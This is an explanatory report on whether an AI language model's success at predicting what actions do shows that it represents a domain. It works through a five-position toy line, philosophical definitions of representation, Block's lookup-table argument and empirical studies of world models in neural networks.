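# Behavioural criteria for whether a language model represents a domain

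## The question: does predicting what actions do show that a model represents a domain?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can often predict the result of an action, such as which piece a chess move would capture, where a left turn in Manhattan would bring a taxi, or which files a command would delete. Researchers disagree about what this ability shows. Some hold that a program that reliably predicts the results of actions in some part of the world must have an internal stand-in for it, often called a world model. Others hold that a large enough collection of rules of thumb could produce the same answers with nothing inside the program that resembles the game, the city or the computer. Under a behavioural criterion, which considers only the model's answers, a model represents a part of the world if it reliably predicts what actions there will do.

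People who evaluate models care about this question because they use scores on tested cases to predict behaviour on untested ones. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) observe in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that the crucial point in these debates is often whether high performance has any chance of carrying over to inputs unlike those in the test.

### Language models, domains and a line of five positions

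A language model operates on tokens: words, pieces of words or single symbols, such as the name of a move. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. To train it, developers take a large body of text, have the model assign probabilities at each point, and adjust its internal numbers so that the token that actually follows becomes more probable. The probability of a whole text is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

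p(x₀, …, xₙ) = p(x₀) · p(x₁ | x₀) · … · p(xₙ | x₀, …, xₙ₋₁)

Developers usually follow this with fine-tuning on selected examples and with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that next-token training is not aimed at teaching a model how environments work, although the training text contains many descriptions of actions and their results.

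In this report, a domain is a part of the world, or a formal system such as a game, described by its possible states, the actions available in each state, and what each action does. The state is everything about the domain at one moment that affects what can happen next. In chess, this includes more than the arrangement of the pieces, because a king that has moved and returned to its square can no longer castle. The transition function takes a state and an action and gives the next state, s′ = δ(s, a), or, if chance is involved, the probability of each possible next state, p(s′ | s, a).

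A very small domain will serve as the running example. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used an agent that moves along a line of up to five positions. It starts at 1, and the only tokens are L (one step left), R (one step right) and "stay". With five positions, the whole transition function fits in a table:

| Position | L | stay | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | illegal | 1 | 2 |
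| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | illegal |

Any legal sequence of tokens determines the agent's position, which is 1 plus the number of Rs minus the number of Ls. The sequence R, R, stay, L, R takes the agent from 1 to 2, 3, 3, 2 and then 3. The shorter sequence R, R also ends at 3, so the same continuations are legal after both.

Vafa and colleagues generated random walks of 100 moves along a line of positions, choosing each move with equal probability from the legal ones, and trained five kinds of neural network to predict the next token. The data contained the moves but not the positions. A perfect predictor would give probability 1/2 to each of the two legal moves at either end of the line and 1/3 to each of the three moves elsewhere, so it would have to determine from the moves alone whether the agent had reached an end. In the five-position version,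 every trained network's most probable next token was a legal move 100% of the time.

### Craik's small-scale model

The idea that anticipating events depends on having a model of them goes back at least to the psychologist Kenneth Craik. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) considered how an engineer can know that a bridge will bear a train before building it. The engineer translates an external process into words, numbers or other symbols, reasons from those symbols to others, and translates the result back into a claim about the world. Machines can go through the same steps. Kelvin's tide predictor, an arrangement of pulleys and levers, looks nothing like the sea, but it combines oscillations of various frequencies into one that closely follows the height of the tide at a given place. Craik counts it as a model because it has a similar "relation-structure" to the tide, meaning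 that it works in the same way as the tide in the respects under consideration.

Craik hypothesised that nervous systems do this too, and that the benefit is being able to try things out with little effort. An organism with a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions can compare alternatives, choose the best and react to situations before they arise. On the line of five positions, an agent at 3 whose goal is 5 could run R, R on an internal counter before moving.

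According to Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*, early AI researchers eagerly adopted the idea of world models, the roboticist Rodney Brooks had abandoned it by the late 1980s, and it later returned as a convenient explanation of what language models could do without specific training. Craik argued that an organism with a model would be able to anticipate events. The behavioural criterion reverses this inference, concluding from the ability to anticipate events that there is a model, which does not follow from Craik's claim. Craik could rely on the fact that modelling was the only way of predicting events then familiar from the physical sciences. Trained neural networks weaken that support because they predict well by means that nobody designed and that researchers only partly understand.

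### Legal moves, outcomes and goals

"Anticipating what actions do" covers three different abilities: naming the legal actions, predicting an action's outcome, and choosing actions that reach a goal. *ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2024), a collection of test questions about planning, defines each exactly. It treats a state s as a set of facts and describes an action a by its preconditions pre(a), the facts it makes true, add(a), and the facts it makes false, del(a). An action is legal in s if s contains all of pre(a). Its outcome is the state (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a), which is s without the facts the action makes false and with the facts it makes true. A plan is a sequence of actions, each legal in the state where it is taken, that ends in a state containing every fact in the goal. On the line, moving right from 3 has the precondition "the agent is at 3", deletes that fact and adds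 "the agent is at 4".

Success at one of these does not guarantee success at another. Positions 2, 3 and 4 allow the same three moves, so a program given only whether the agent is at the left end, at the right end or in between could list the legal moves at every position but could not predict where R leads from 2, 3 or 4. A program that outputs R every time reaches 5 from any starting point without predicting anything. Kokel and colleagues make the more general point that an agent that reaches a goal may be unable to plan.

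Next-token training exercises different abilities depending on what the text records. In a bare list of moves, the next token is always an action. If the record also prints the position after every move, as in 1 R 2 R 3 L 2, the model has to choose an action after each number and predict the outcome after each letter. Zhu makes this connection for records of observations and actions in general, and warns that a model may produce plausible sequences without having learned accurately what actions do.

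How far the abilities separate in actual language models is an empirical matter. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, put 1,040 planning questions to eleven openly available models and looked for the smallest number of underlying abilities that would account for the pattern of right and wrong answers. Two gave the best balance of fit and simplicity. In their formula, the probability that model i answers question j correctly is

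pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ₁ − bⱼ₁) · σ(θᵢ₂ − bⱼ₂)

where the θs are the model's abilities, the bs are the question's difficulties, and σ turns any number into a probability. Because the two terms multiply, strength in one ability cannot fully make up for weakness in the other. Questions about legal actions and immediate outcomes drew mainly on what Huang and colleagues call operational reasoning, as did checking whether a proposed plan works. Questions about which facts can ever come true, and which facts every plan must pass through, drew mainly on "structural enumeration". Larger models and longer reasoning improved operational reasoning and barely moved structural enumeration. So naming legal moves and predicting outcomes do seem to belong together, while seeing where whole sequences of actions can lead is a different matter. The largest of these models had 27 billion parameters, though, and the gap may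 look different in the strongest current systems.

Training can also improve prediction without improving action. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. They rewarded the first for predicting what really followed an action, and the second for predicting a real observation from some other moment. The first copy predicted outcomes better, at 57.00% against 27.25%. But without a list of legal actions, 65.32% of its steps failed, against 49.61% for the second copy, and it completed the task in 8.95% of attempts, against 14.52%. With the list, the first copy did slightly better, at 37.30% against 34.55%.

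This does not show that the two abilities are independent. Failed steps include badly formed commands as well as illegal ones, and a model that has learned to give wrong answers when asked for a prediction may still use better information when it acts. But a higher score for predicting outcomes evidently does not always come with better choices, so a claim that a model "knows what actions do" should specify which ability the test measured.

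### The argument and its premises

Suppose that a model has passed a test of outcomes. Getting from there to representation takes an argument, which runs roughly as follows.

1. In the tested cases, the model reliably predicts the outcomes of actions in the domain.
2. The tested cases show how the model behaves across the domain (the coverage premise).
3. Nothing simpler than a representation of the domain explains the model's success (the explanation premise).
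4. The internal states that explain the success deserve the name of representation (the representation premise).
5. Therefore the model represents the domain.

Testing every input is infeasible even on the line. There are only thirteen legal combinations of a position and a move, but the networks of Vafa and colleagues received histories, and the line allows roughly 3 × 10⁴³ legal histories of 100 moves. If a network reduces every history to a position, a few well-chosen questions are enough to test everything, but if it responds to surface features, such as the last few moves, no feasible test covers every case. A random sample can be used to estimate the error rate on other histories drawn in the same way, but it gives little information about kinds of history that the sampling makes rare. How much a test covers therefore depends partly on how the model works, which the test was meant to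 reveal.

Manhattan's streets are a less artificial case. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn taxi routes and found that the predicted next turn was valid nearly 100% of the time. The networks also usually found the shortest route, but their performance broke down when the researchers introduced detours. The high rate of valid turns was therefore a poor guide to how the networks would cope with a closed street.

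The explanation premise can fail even where coverage is complete. On the line, "stay" is legal at every position, so a program that ignored the history and always output "stay" would match the networks' perfect score for legal moves. Nothing suggests that the trained networks did this, but the score alone cannot rule it out. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2025), describes a real example. A network that classified photographs of skin lesions had learned to treat a ruler in the picture as a sign of malignancy, because the malignant lesions in its data more often had rulers beside them. The network was using a heuristic, a rule of thumb that works in some range of cases without following how the domain works, and it performed well on photographs like those in its training set. Li and colleagues note that a table of memorised answers could predict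 the states of a simple game perfectly, and they see no use in calling such a table a model of the game.

The representation premise concerns what to call the mechanism once someone has found it. A network might keep a running count of the agent's position and update it with each move, much as Kelvin's pulleys follow the tide. Or it might store no position and recount the Rs and Ls from the beginning for each question that requires it. Both networks would answer correctly for the same general reason, and neither would be using a shortcut of the kind in the ruler example. No further outcome test will settle whether the recounting network represents the line or merely computes facts about it on demand, because the two networks give identical answers.

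### Proof, requirement or evidence

The behavioural criterion has stronger and weaker versions, and much of the disagreement about it is between people defending one version and people attacking another. The strongest version treats good prediction as proof that a model represents the domain. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that predicting the next token well "means that you understand the underlying reality" behind it. Taken literally, this means that all the premises above are true whenever prediction is good enough. The Manhattan result is evidence against this claim for any standard of "well" that a model could meet by passing a test of valid turns, although a defender can always reply that the networks did not yet predict well enough.

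One can also treat successful prediction as necessary for representation, so that failure shows the model does not represent the domain. This is separate from the claim that success proves representation, and the older debate about machine intelligence made a similar distinction. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Alan Turing held that a machine which did well in a conversational imitation game was thinking, but did not hold that a machine which did badly was not. Language models can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the domain, such as misreading a question. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on models' internal activations to judge whether proposed answers to planning questions were valid. It was right 66% of the time on average, against 50% for the models' own stated judgements. The classifier may have picked up information that the models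 never use, but the gap is a reason not to treat every wrong answer as ignorance. Li and colleagues do not require a model to predict outcomes, because they count a representation of the current state as a world model even if it cannot simulate actions.

The most defensible version treats successful prediction as evidence, which can be strong or weak and which later results can overturn. Graham Oppy and David Dowe, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, favour a reading of this kind for Turing's test, on which many long sessions with varied and expert questioners count for far more than one short success. The reasoning has a simple form in probability theory. Write R for "the model represents the domain" and E for "it passes the test". Then

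P(R | E) / P(not R | E) = [P(E | R) / P(E | not R)] × [P(R) / P(not R)]

Passing a test is evidence of representation to the extent that a model without one would probably have failed. Passing the test of legal moves on the line is weak evidence, since "stay" is always a correct answer. Asking for the agent's position is a better test, because a program that guessed among the five positions would get twenty questions in a row right about once in a hundred trillion attempts. But guessing is only one alternative to representation. If all twenty histories had ten moves or fewer, a program that counted only the last ten moves would answer every question correctly, and the test would not distinguish it from a program that counted every move. A single history of fifteen moves would distinguish them if it were chosen so that the two programs gave different answers.

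## What it means to represent a domain

Outcome tests cannot distinguish the network that keeps a running count of the agent's position from the one that recounts the moves each time, but a definition of "represent" might. Some definitions concern a network's internal states and others only its behaviour. One concerns neither, because it makes meaning depend on a community of speakers.

### Two routes to a simplified world

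Li and colleagues define a world model by comparing two routes from the world to a simplified version of it. Their example is a hypothetical neural network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner. The world, W, is the real living room with the robot in it. A camera serves as the observation function, α, which turns the world into the network's input, X. The network uses this input to compute its output, Y, which drives the robot's motors. Li and colleagues split the network in two at some layer. The first part, f₁, turns the input into the activations at that layer, Z, and the second part, f₂, turns those activations into the output.

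The simplified world, M, is the robot's position on a floor plan of the room. A function φ maps the real room directly to that position, as a person could by looking. The other route to M goes through the network. The camera produces an image, f₁ turns the image into activations, and a function g turns the activations into a point on the plan.

```
X ── f₁ ──> Z ── f₂ ──> Y
↑           │
α           g
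│           ↓
W ── φ ───> M
```

The network contains the world model if both routes always lead to the same point:

φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))) for every state w of the world.

Mathematicians say that such a diagram commutes. Networks are rarely exact, so Li and colleagues accept agreement to a good approximation.

Both φ and g must be simple, and researchers must choose in advance which functions count as simple. Without this restriction every network would contain a world model, because one could pick any g, call its results M, and define φ as the route through the network. A complicated g could also perform the computation that is supposed to happen in the network. Researchers often allow only linear functions for g, which compute weighted sums of the activations. Simplicity is harder to define for φ when the world is a living room. Li and colleagues settle for functions that a person can describe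 in understandable terms, and admit that this class is vague.

On the line, w is a walk with all its moves and positions. The observation function keeps the moves and drops the positions, and φ gives the agent's current position. For the walk R, R, stay, L, R, the direct route applies φ to w and gives 3. The other route passes the five tokens through the first part of the network and applies g to the resulting activations, and it must also give 3. The two routes must agree for every other legal walk too.

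This definition does not require a lasting record. If the recounting network briefly holds its total in activations at some layer while computing an answer, and a linear function can read the total from them, then the diagram commutes at that layer, at least for the questions that trigger a recount. Li and colleagues call a model that works in only part of the world "local", and they suspect that general-purpose systems contain local models at best.

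### Structure that the network did not create

A diagram can commute even if the network has learned nothing about the domain, because the input may already contain the domain's structure. For example, a table of how often each word occurs near each other word in a large body of text already contains a rough linear model of some facts about the world, such as which city is the capital of which country. Li and colleagues point out that simple linear projections of such counts come remarkably close to GloVe, a well-known method of turning words into vectors. A network that received these counts as input could therefore have geography in its activations without having learned any. The same can happen with systems that change over time. Floris Takens proved that, under mild conditions, 2n + 1 successive readings of a single quantity are enough to reconstruct a smooth system with n variables,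 so a network that receives such readings already has the system's dynamics in its input.

Li and colleagues therefore call a world model "learned" only if no comparably simple function could read M directly from the input. They call it "emergent" only if no simple function could read M from the output. This second condition excludes cases such as a network whose task is to report the mood of a text, since that network would almost inevitably encode the mood internally.

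In the line example, both conditions are sensitive to details of the setup. Suppose the input has three slots for each step, with a 1 in the slot for the move made and a 0 in the other two. The agent's position is then a weighted sum of the input, equal to 1 plus the number of Rs minus the number of Ls. If simple means linear, a position stored as a single number is not a learned world model, even if the network tracks it reliably. It is still emergent, because a perfect predictor gives the same output at 2, 3 and 4.

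By contrast, no weighted sum of the moves can be high when the agent is at either end and low when it is in the middle. Four stays finish at 1 and four Rs finish at 5, while R, R, stay, stay and stay, stay, R, R both finish at 3. At each step, both pairs of histories contain one stay and one R, so any weighted sum gives the two pairs the same total. A network that represents in linear form whether the agent is at an end must therefore have computed it. But a perfect predictor gives "stay" a higher probability at the ends than elsewhere, so this fact is also plain from the output, and a model of it is learned without being emergent. Five separate markers, one for each position, would meet both conditions. Whether a network that encodes the agent's position meets them can therefore depend on the form in which researchers look for that information.

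Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that linear functions could read the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of Llama-2, a family of language models. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) count this as compelling evidence that such models have coherent representations of space and time. Li and colleagues reply that showing that the models learned this structure would take more work, because word counts already contain much of it. Both views can be right, because the activations carry the information regardless of how much of it the network had to work out.

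A diagram can also commute while the rest of the network ignores the model. Suppose one part of the activations holds the agent's position, another part holds only whether the agent is at the left end, at the right end or in between, and f₂ uses only the latter. A linear function would read the position correctly after every walk, yet the position would have no effect on any prediction. Li and colleagues call a world model "causal" only if it determines the output or some aspect of it. In the strongest case there is a function φ₂ from M to Y such that

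φ₂(g(z)) = f₂(z),

so that the simplified world fixes the whole output, as the vacuum cleaner's place on the floor plan fixes its motion. They think it unlikely that anyone will find so complete a model inside ChatGPT. Their example of a partial one is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One neuron followed whether the review was favourable. When the researchers held it at zero the network wrote negative text, and when they held it at one it wrote positive text, although the neuron alone did not generally determine the next character.

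Researchers cannot tell from ordinary walks whether a stored position affects a model's predictions. A perfect predictor's probabilities fit the position on every walk, whichever part of the activations it uses. For the position to be causal, the equation must also hold for altered activations, including combinations that no walk produces, so researchers intervene in networks to test this.

Under this definition, a model can pass every behavioural test without containing a world model, so Li and colleagues deny that perfect accuracy is enough. Where the equations hold only approximately, they conclude that a world model explains part of the behaviour, and heuristics may explain the rest.

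### What the state does for the system

Cognitive scientists use representations to explain how animals and people deal with things that are not immediately present. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, bases a definition on this explanatory role. An internal state R of a system S represents a feature z if R carries information about z (information), S can use that information (exploitability), using it enables S to behave robustly with respect to z (behaviour), and R plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces that behaviour (role). Yetman holds that these conditions are jointly sufficient but takes no position on whether they are necessary.

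The information condition is easy to meet. Yetman measures information by how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another,

I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z),

where H is entropy, the average surprise at learning a variable's value, and the condition requires only that I be above zero. If all five positions are equally likely, the agent's position has an entropy of about 2.32 bits. A state that records only "left end", "right end" or "in between" carries about 1.37 bits of information about the position, more than half, although it cannot tell 2 from 4.

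The remaining conditions rule out more cases. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto. Someone who can use the map only to soak up spilled milk cannot exploit its information about the streets. The map also carries information about the ink available at the printing works, but it does not represent the ink, because nothing its owner does depends on the ink.

Yetman requires behaviour to be robust, but not necessarily successful. A behaviour is robust if small changes in the circumstances would not disturb it, including changes that never happen. A traveller who holds a map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but it would be odd to say that the traveller has no map. Similarly, a network on the line could keep a perfect count but report its mirror image, answering 4 when the agent is at 2 and 2 when it is at 4. It would be wrong everywhere except at 3 and would still meet all four conditions.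 Failure on an outcome test is therefore poor evidence that a representation is missing. Passing every test would establish robust behaviour, but someone would still have to find the internal state that makes it possible.

A representation must also be able to be wrong, a requirement that Millière and Buckner (2026) regard as essential in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Suppose flies, and sometimes bees, cause some state in a frog's brain. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "fly or bee" and is never mistaken. The program that counts only its last ten moves raises the same problem. After fifteen moves, its total may differ from the agent's position. Either the program misrepresents the position or it correctly represents the net movement over those ten moves.

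Many philosophers settle such cases by function, holding that a state represents what evolution or learning selected it to track. Suppose training on long walks shaped the total because it helped to predict legal moves. Legal moves depend on position, so on this view the total is a faulty representation of position. But if every training walk had ten moves or fewer, the two quantities never differed, and selection alone could not have favoured one over the other. The view also raises a doubt about language models in particular, because next-token training selects states for predicting text and so may give them the function of tracking features of text rather than the world it describes. Millière and Buckner report the reply that fine-tuning on human preferences rewards factual accuracy and so can select for tracking the world. If that is right, two models that give the same answers could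 represent different things because they were trained differently.

### Belief is a stricter standard

People often move from saying that a model represents the board to saying that it believes a square is empty. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four criteria for attributing beliefs to a model. The criteria apply to an internal state that marks sentences as true or false, and a state can meet each one to a degree. Accuracy requires the markings to be mostly correct where the model can be expected to know the answer. Coherence requires them to be logically consistent and to survive rephrasing, so that "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" are marked the same way. Uniformity requires the same method of reading the markings to work across subjects such as cities, numbers and people. Use requires the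 model to rely on the markings in producing its output.

No criterion is enough alone. Levinstein and Herrmann re-examined a method that had used a model's activations to classify a set of plain statements as true or false with high accuracy. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The method had evidently detected something that coincided with truth in the original set.

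These criteria are too strict for the question of whether a model represents a domain. A network whose only tokens are L, R and "stay" has no sentences to mark as true, but it may track the agent's position perfectly. Herrmann and Levinstein also have a particular reason for examining a model's internals. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a language model cannot collect winnings and may not be motivated by them. They add that language models do not plan over the long term or act on the world except through text. That part of the argument has weakened now that developers connect models to tools and use them as agents, which leave a much richer record of choices.

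### Having a map and knowing what moves do

Li and colleagues' M is a model of states, and they leave the effects of actions to future work. The behavioural criterion, however, concerns what actions do. In 2024 the MIT computer scientist Jacob Andreas proposed a spectrum of models, which Mitchell describes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. It separates these two kinds of model by the questions each can be used to answer. A lookup table gives answers only to the questions stored in it. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the sun, but not where Mercury will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows Mercury's position tomorrow, but not how the Earth's orbit would change if the sun were 5% heavier. That requires a simulator that includes the forces at work.

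For the line, a record of the current position is a map. An orrery also includes the rule that R raises the position by one and L lowers it by one, except at the ends. A simulator could also work out where R, R would lead if someone built a wall between 3 and 4.

The boundary between a map and an orrery is less clear inside a network than on a desk. If g reads the correct position after every walk, then it reads 3 before a certain R and 4 after it. The readings obey the transition function automatically:

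g(z′) = δ(g(z), a),

where z and z′ are the activations before and after the action a. This holds for the recounting network as well, although it never computes a new position from an old one. So an accurate state model will always move in step with the domain, and that alone does not show that the network has a rule for what actions do. Better evidence would be an ability to apply the rule to a position that the agent has not reached, for instance to say where L, L would lead if the agent were at 4. Millière and Buckner draw the line in a similar place. They contrast a static map, which guides the next response, with a model that a system can run "offline" to try out possible futures. They find no evidence of the latter in Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, although its activations do contain the state of the board.

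In the talk *Language Models as World Models*, Andreas (2024) treated each sentence of a story as an instruction to update a description of the situation. If Janet gives Jack a top, Jack now has it and Janet does not, even though the text never says so. The experiments tested whether the activations of fairly small language models from about 2019 contained such updated descriptions. In one set of texts, people poured and mixed coloured liquids in beakers. A linear function recovered the complete state of a beaker about 75% of the time. Assuming that nothing ever changed gave 63%, so only the difference of about twelve points is evidence that the models tracked the effects of the instructions. Andreas thought that these models probably kept, for each object, the most recent text about it and what that text implied, which is closer to a written record than to a working model of the situation.

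Mitchell (2025) classed language models' ability to follow who is doing what in a story as something like an orrery, and knew of little evidence for detailed causal simulators. She also noted that maps and orreries are useful only to someone who can read them, and that it is unclear what acts as the reader inside a brain or a network. Yetman's exploitability condition gives a partial answer, which is that the reader is whatever later part of the system has behaviour that depends on the map's content.

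### If the right dispositions are enough

All the definitions so far require some internal state, but an older tradition does not. Decision theorists derive a person's beliefs and desires from a pattern of preferences, and, as Herrmann and Levinstein concede, people explained one another's behaviour in terms of belief and desire very successfully with almost no access to brains. Cappelen and Dever, whose view Millière and Buckner summarise, apply this approach to language models. People reliably recognise when a person or a chatbot is answering a question. Answering makes sense only given beliefs and intentions, so whatever justifies calling a chatbot's output an answer also justifies ascribing beliefs and intentions to the chatbot.

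Applied to domains, the view would be that representing the line just means being disposed to answer questions about it correctly, however they are asked. The behavioural criterion is then true by definition. The argument no longer needs the explanation premise or the representation premise, because there is no hidden fact for them to establish. A model that would pass every possible test represents the domain, and the running-count and recounting networks represent it equally. The argument still needs the coverage premise, because the disposition extends to questions nobody has tried, so a good score on a thousand questions is only evidence that a model represents the domain.

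The standard objection to dispositionalism is a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, in which a machine holds an intelligent conversation by looking up every reply in a database of all possible exchanges. The machine has all the right dispositions, but few people want to credit it with understanding. A dispositionalist can accept that it would understand and add that no such machine could exist. Even the toy line has far more histories than any table could hold, and Millière and Buckner note that language models can memorise only a limited amount and that they produce text absent from their training data.

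If representing the line consists in predicting well, then we can't explain a model's good predictions by saying that it represents the line. People who want to know whether a model's success will carry over to new cases usually want that explanation. The stability of a model's outputs is a further difficulty. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have robust internal representations, but they leave open whether the models' outputs are stable enough to count as pursuing goals. They find behaviour in games suggestive but the evidence as a whole inconclusive.

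### Anticipation as representation

The psychologist Mark Bickhard ties representation to action more closely than anyone discussed so far. In *Function, Anticipation, Representation*, he says that an animal choosing what to do needs some indication of which interactions are possible where it is. The indication can be false, because the animal may try the interaction and find that it fails. Bickhard holds that representation begins with this possibility of being true or false. The indication's content is the set of conditions under which the interaction would succeed. A frog that is ready to flick its tongue and eat represents its situation as one for tongue-flicking and eating, and need not represent the fly as a fly.

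On this view, a position on the line consists of what the agent can do from there. The agent can make three Rs in a row from 2, but only two from 3 and one from 4. An agent that correctly anticipated all such possibilities would know everything there is to know about its position, without a separate inner symbol for "3".

Bickhard argues against the idea that a state represents whatever it corresponds to. Correspondence either holds or fails, so it can't distinguish an incorrect representation from no representation at all. The definition by Li and colleagues partly answers this objection, because g can give the value 3 when the agent is at 4. But that value counts as an error only because researchers chose to compare it with the agent's position.

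Bickhard's account resembles the behavioural criterion in its strongest form, with an added condition that language models do not obviously meet. Whether an anticipation succeeds must matter to the system itself. Bickhard grounds this condition in self-maintenance. A candle flame maintains the heat and airflow it needs to keep burning, and a bacterium swims while the sugar around it is increasing and tumbles when it is decreasing. Functions that come from designers or users, such as those of a word-processing program, one of Bickhard's examples, do not count. A history of selection does not count either, because a lion assembled by chance, molecule for molecule like one in a zoo, would have a working heart without that history. By this standard, a language model that passed every test would still represent nothing for itself, because its predictions would be right or wrong only for its users.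 An artificial system whose survival depended on its own anticipations might be a different case.

### Meaning as a standing among speakers

Inferentialists, who follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, hold that the meaning of a claim lies in its role in giving and asking for reasons. A speaker who asserts something takes on a commitment, which others can challenge and to which the speaker may or may not be entitled. In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) applies this view to world models, arguing that representation occurs but gets its content from the practice of giving and asking for reasons, and cannot supply that practice with content. Fenoglio describes a world model as "a representation without a practice" and argues that making it richer does not bring it closer to meaning.

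Fenoglio considers the reply that some proposed systems, like people, keep only what is relevant to the task, and answers that the systems' designers decide what is relevant. Fenoglio's criterion for taking part in the practice is "positional", meaning that others can hold a participant to account and the participant bears the consequences. No behavioural evidence can satisfy this criterion. A model that passed every test would produce sentences that people could use and assess, but it would not itself be claiming anything, even if researchers found a perfect map of the line in its activations. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position.

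Not everyone who explains meaning by inferential role reaches this conclusion. According to Millière and Buckner, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill locate the relevant roles in the relations among a system's own concepts, and argue that language models can learn these relations from text. The dispute is over whether a state can be correct or incorrect without a community that treats it so. This has little bearing on prediction, and Fenoglio accepts that better internal models may improve prediction and control. On Fenoglio's view, neither a network that counts every move nor one that counts only the last ten represents its domain, however much their predictions differ.

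## How understanding differs from pattern-matching

A model's good predictions show that it represents a domain only if nothing simpler explains them. People who think something simpler does explain them often say that the model is only matching patterns, but they can mean different things by that. The model might return stored answers, or it might apply rules that work in familiar cases and fail in unfamiliar ones. Evidence that it isn't returning stored answers may not rule out that it is applying such rules.

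### From a stored table to a general rule

The simplest alternative to a representation is a table that pairs each complete history with the correct answer. On the line of five positions, one row would pair R, R, stay, L, R with position 3. Adding "stay" to the end does not change the answer, but a program that uses the table cannot give it unless the table also has a row for the longer history.

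A local heuristic covers many histories. After an L the agent cannot be at 5, so R is legal, and after an R it cannot be at 1, so L is legal. If the Rs exceed the Ls by four over any stretch of a legal history, the agent was at 5 at the end of that stretch. A program could contain hundreds of true rules like these without keeping track of the agent's position. It would have gaps, since the first two rules don't determine whether a second R may follow the first. Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a network that played the video game Breakout well until researchers shifted the paddle vertically by a few pixels. The network seems to have relied on arrangements of pixels specific to the original game.

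Some shortcuts always work, but only for one task. Every L or R takes the agent from an odd-numbered position to an even-numbered one or back. A program can therefore tell whether the agent's position is odd or even by checking whether the total number of Ls and Rs is odd or even. This works for a history of any length, but it cannot distinguish position 2 from position 4.

The far end of the scale is one compact rule for the whole domain, which is to start at 1 and look up each new position in the transition table. This rule also uses a lookup table, but the table's thirteen legal entries pair positions with moves, so they are enough for walks of any length, whereas a table of histories needs a new row for every walk. Calling a program a lookup table is therefore not very informative without knowing what it looks up.

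### Block's lookup-table argument

Ned Block's conversation machine, which takes its replies from a database of all possible exchanges, belongs at the beginning of this scale. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) used it to attack a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. "Intelligence" here means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than others.

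1. If the definition is correct, anything with this capacity is intelligent.
2. There are only finitely many strings of sentences that a person could type in an hour, so the hour-long conversations in which one party replies sensibly form a finite list.
3. A large team could in principle write out the list, and a simple machine could search it. At each turn the machine would pick any listed conversation that begins like the present one and type its next sentence.
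4. This machine would have the capacity to reply sensibly for an hour, whatever the other party typed.
5. The machine would not be intelligent.
6. Therefore the definition is wrong, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

The argument depends mostly on premise 5. Block says that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every clever reply in advance. Similarly, someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other may seem to be a genius, but the games are no evidence of it. Still, Block thinks the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by a cosmic accident, because its processing is so elementary. He admits that he cannot say what richer kind of processing intelligence requires.

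A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. If that is right, an observer could in principle detect the lack from the machine's behaviour, and the conclusion about internal processes would not follow.

The argument also applies to domains if we replace "is intelligent" with "represents the domain", and for a small domain someone could actually build the table. Li and colleagues use the example of tic-tac-toe. If play stops as soon as somebody wins, there are 549,946 possible sequences of moves, counting the empty board and unfinished games, and a phone could store the resulting board for each. A program that looks up boards in this table would answer every question about which board a sequence leads to, but nothing in it would connect two sequences that lead to the same board.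 This makes premise 5 easier to accept here than for conversation. People who define representation as having the right dispositions can't dismiss this table as impossible to build. They must either accept that the program represents tic-tac-toe or add a condition about how a program arrives at its answers.

### The reply from size

Block considers the objection that the conversation machine would be impossibly large. The psychologist George Miller estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. If only 10¹⁵ of them make sense and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, the machine's list would have (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block answers that the machine need only be logically possible, because the definition he is criticizing is a claim about the concept of intelligence.

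This answer works against a definition, but the explanation premise is a claim about why an actual network succeeds, and a table too large to exist cannot be the reason. The line shows how quickly such tables grow. Let Nₜ(i) be the number of legal histories of t moves that end at position i. The agent can reach i by staying there or by arriving from a neighbouring position, so

Nₜ₊₁(i) = Nₜ(i − 1) + Nₜ(i) + Nₜ(i + 1),

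where positions beyond the ends contribute nothing. Starting with a single history at position 1 and adding up the five positions gives these totals:

| Moves | Legal histories | Entries in the transition table |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 13 |
| 10 | 14,411 | 13 |
| 20 | about 334 million | 13 |
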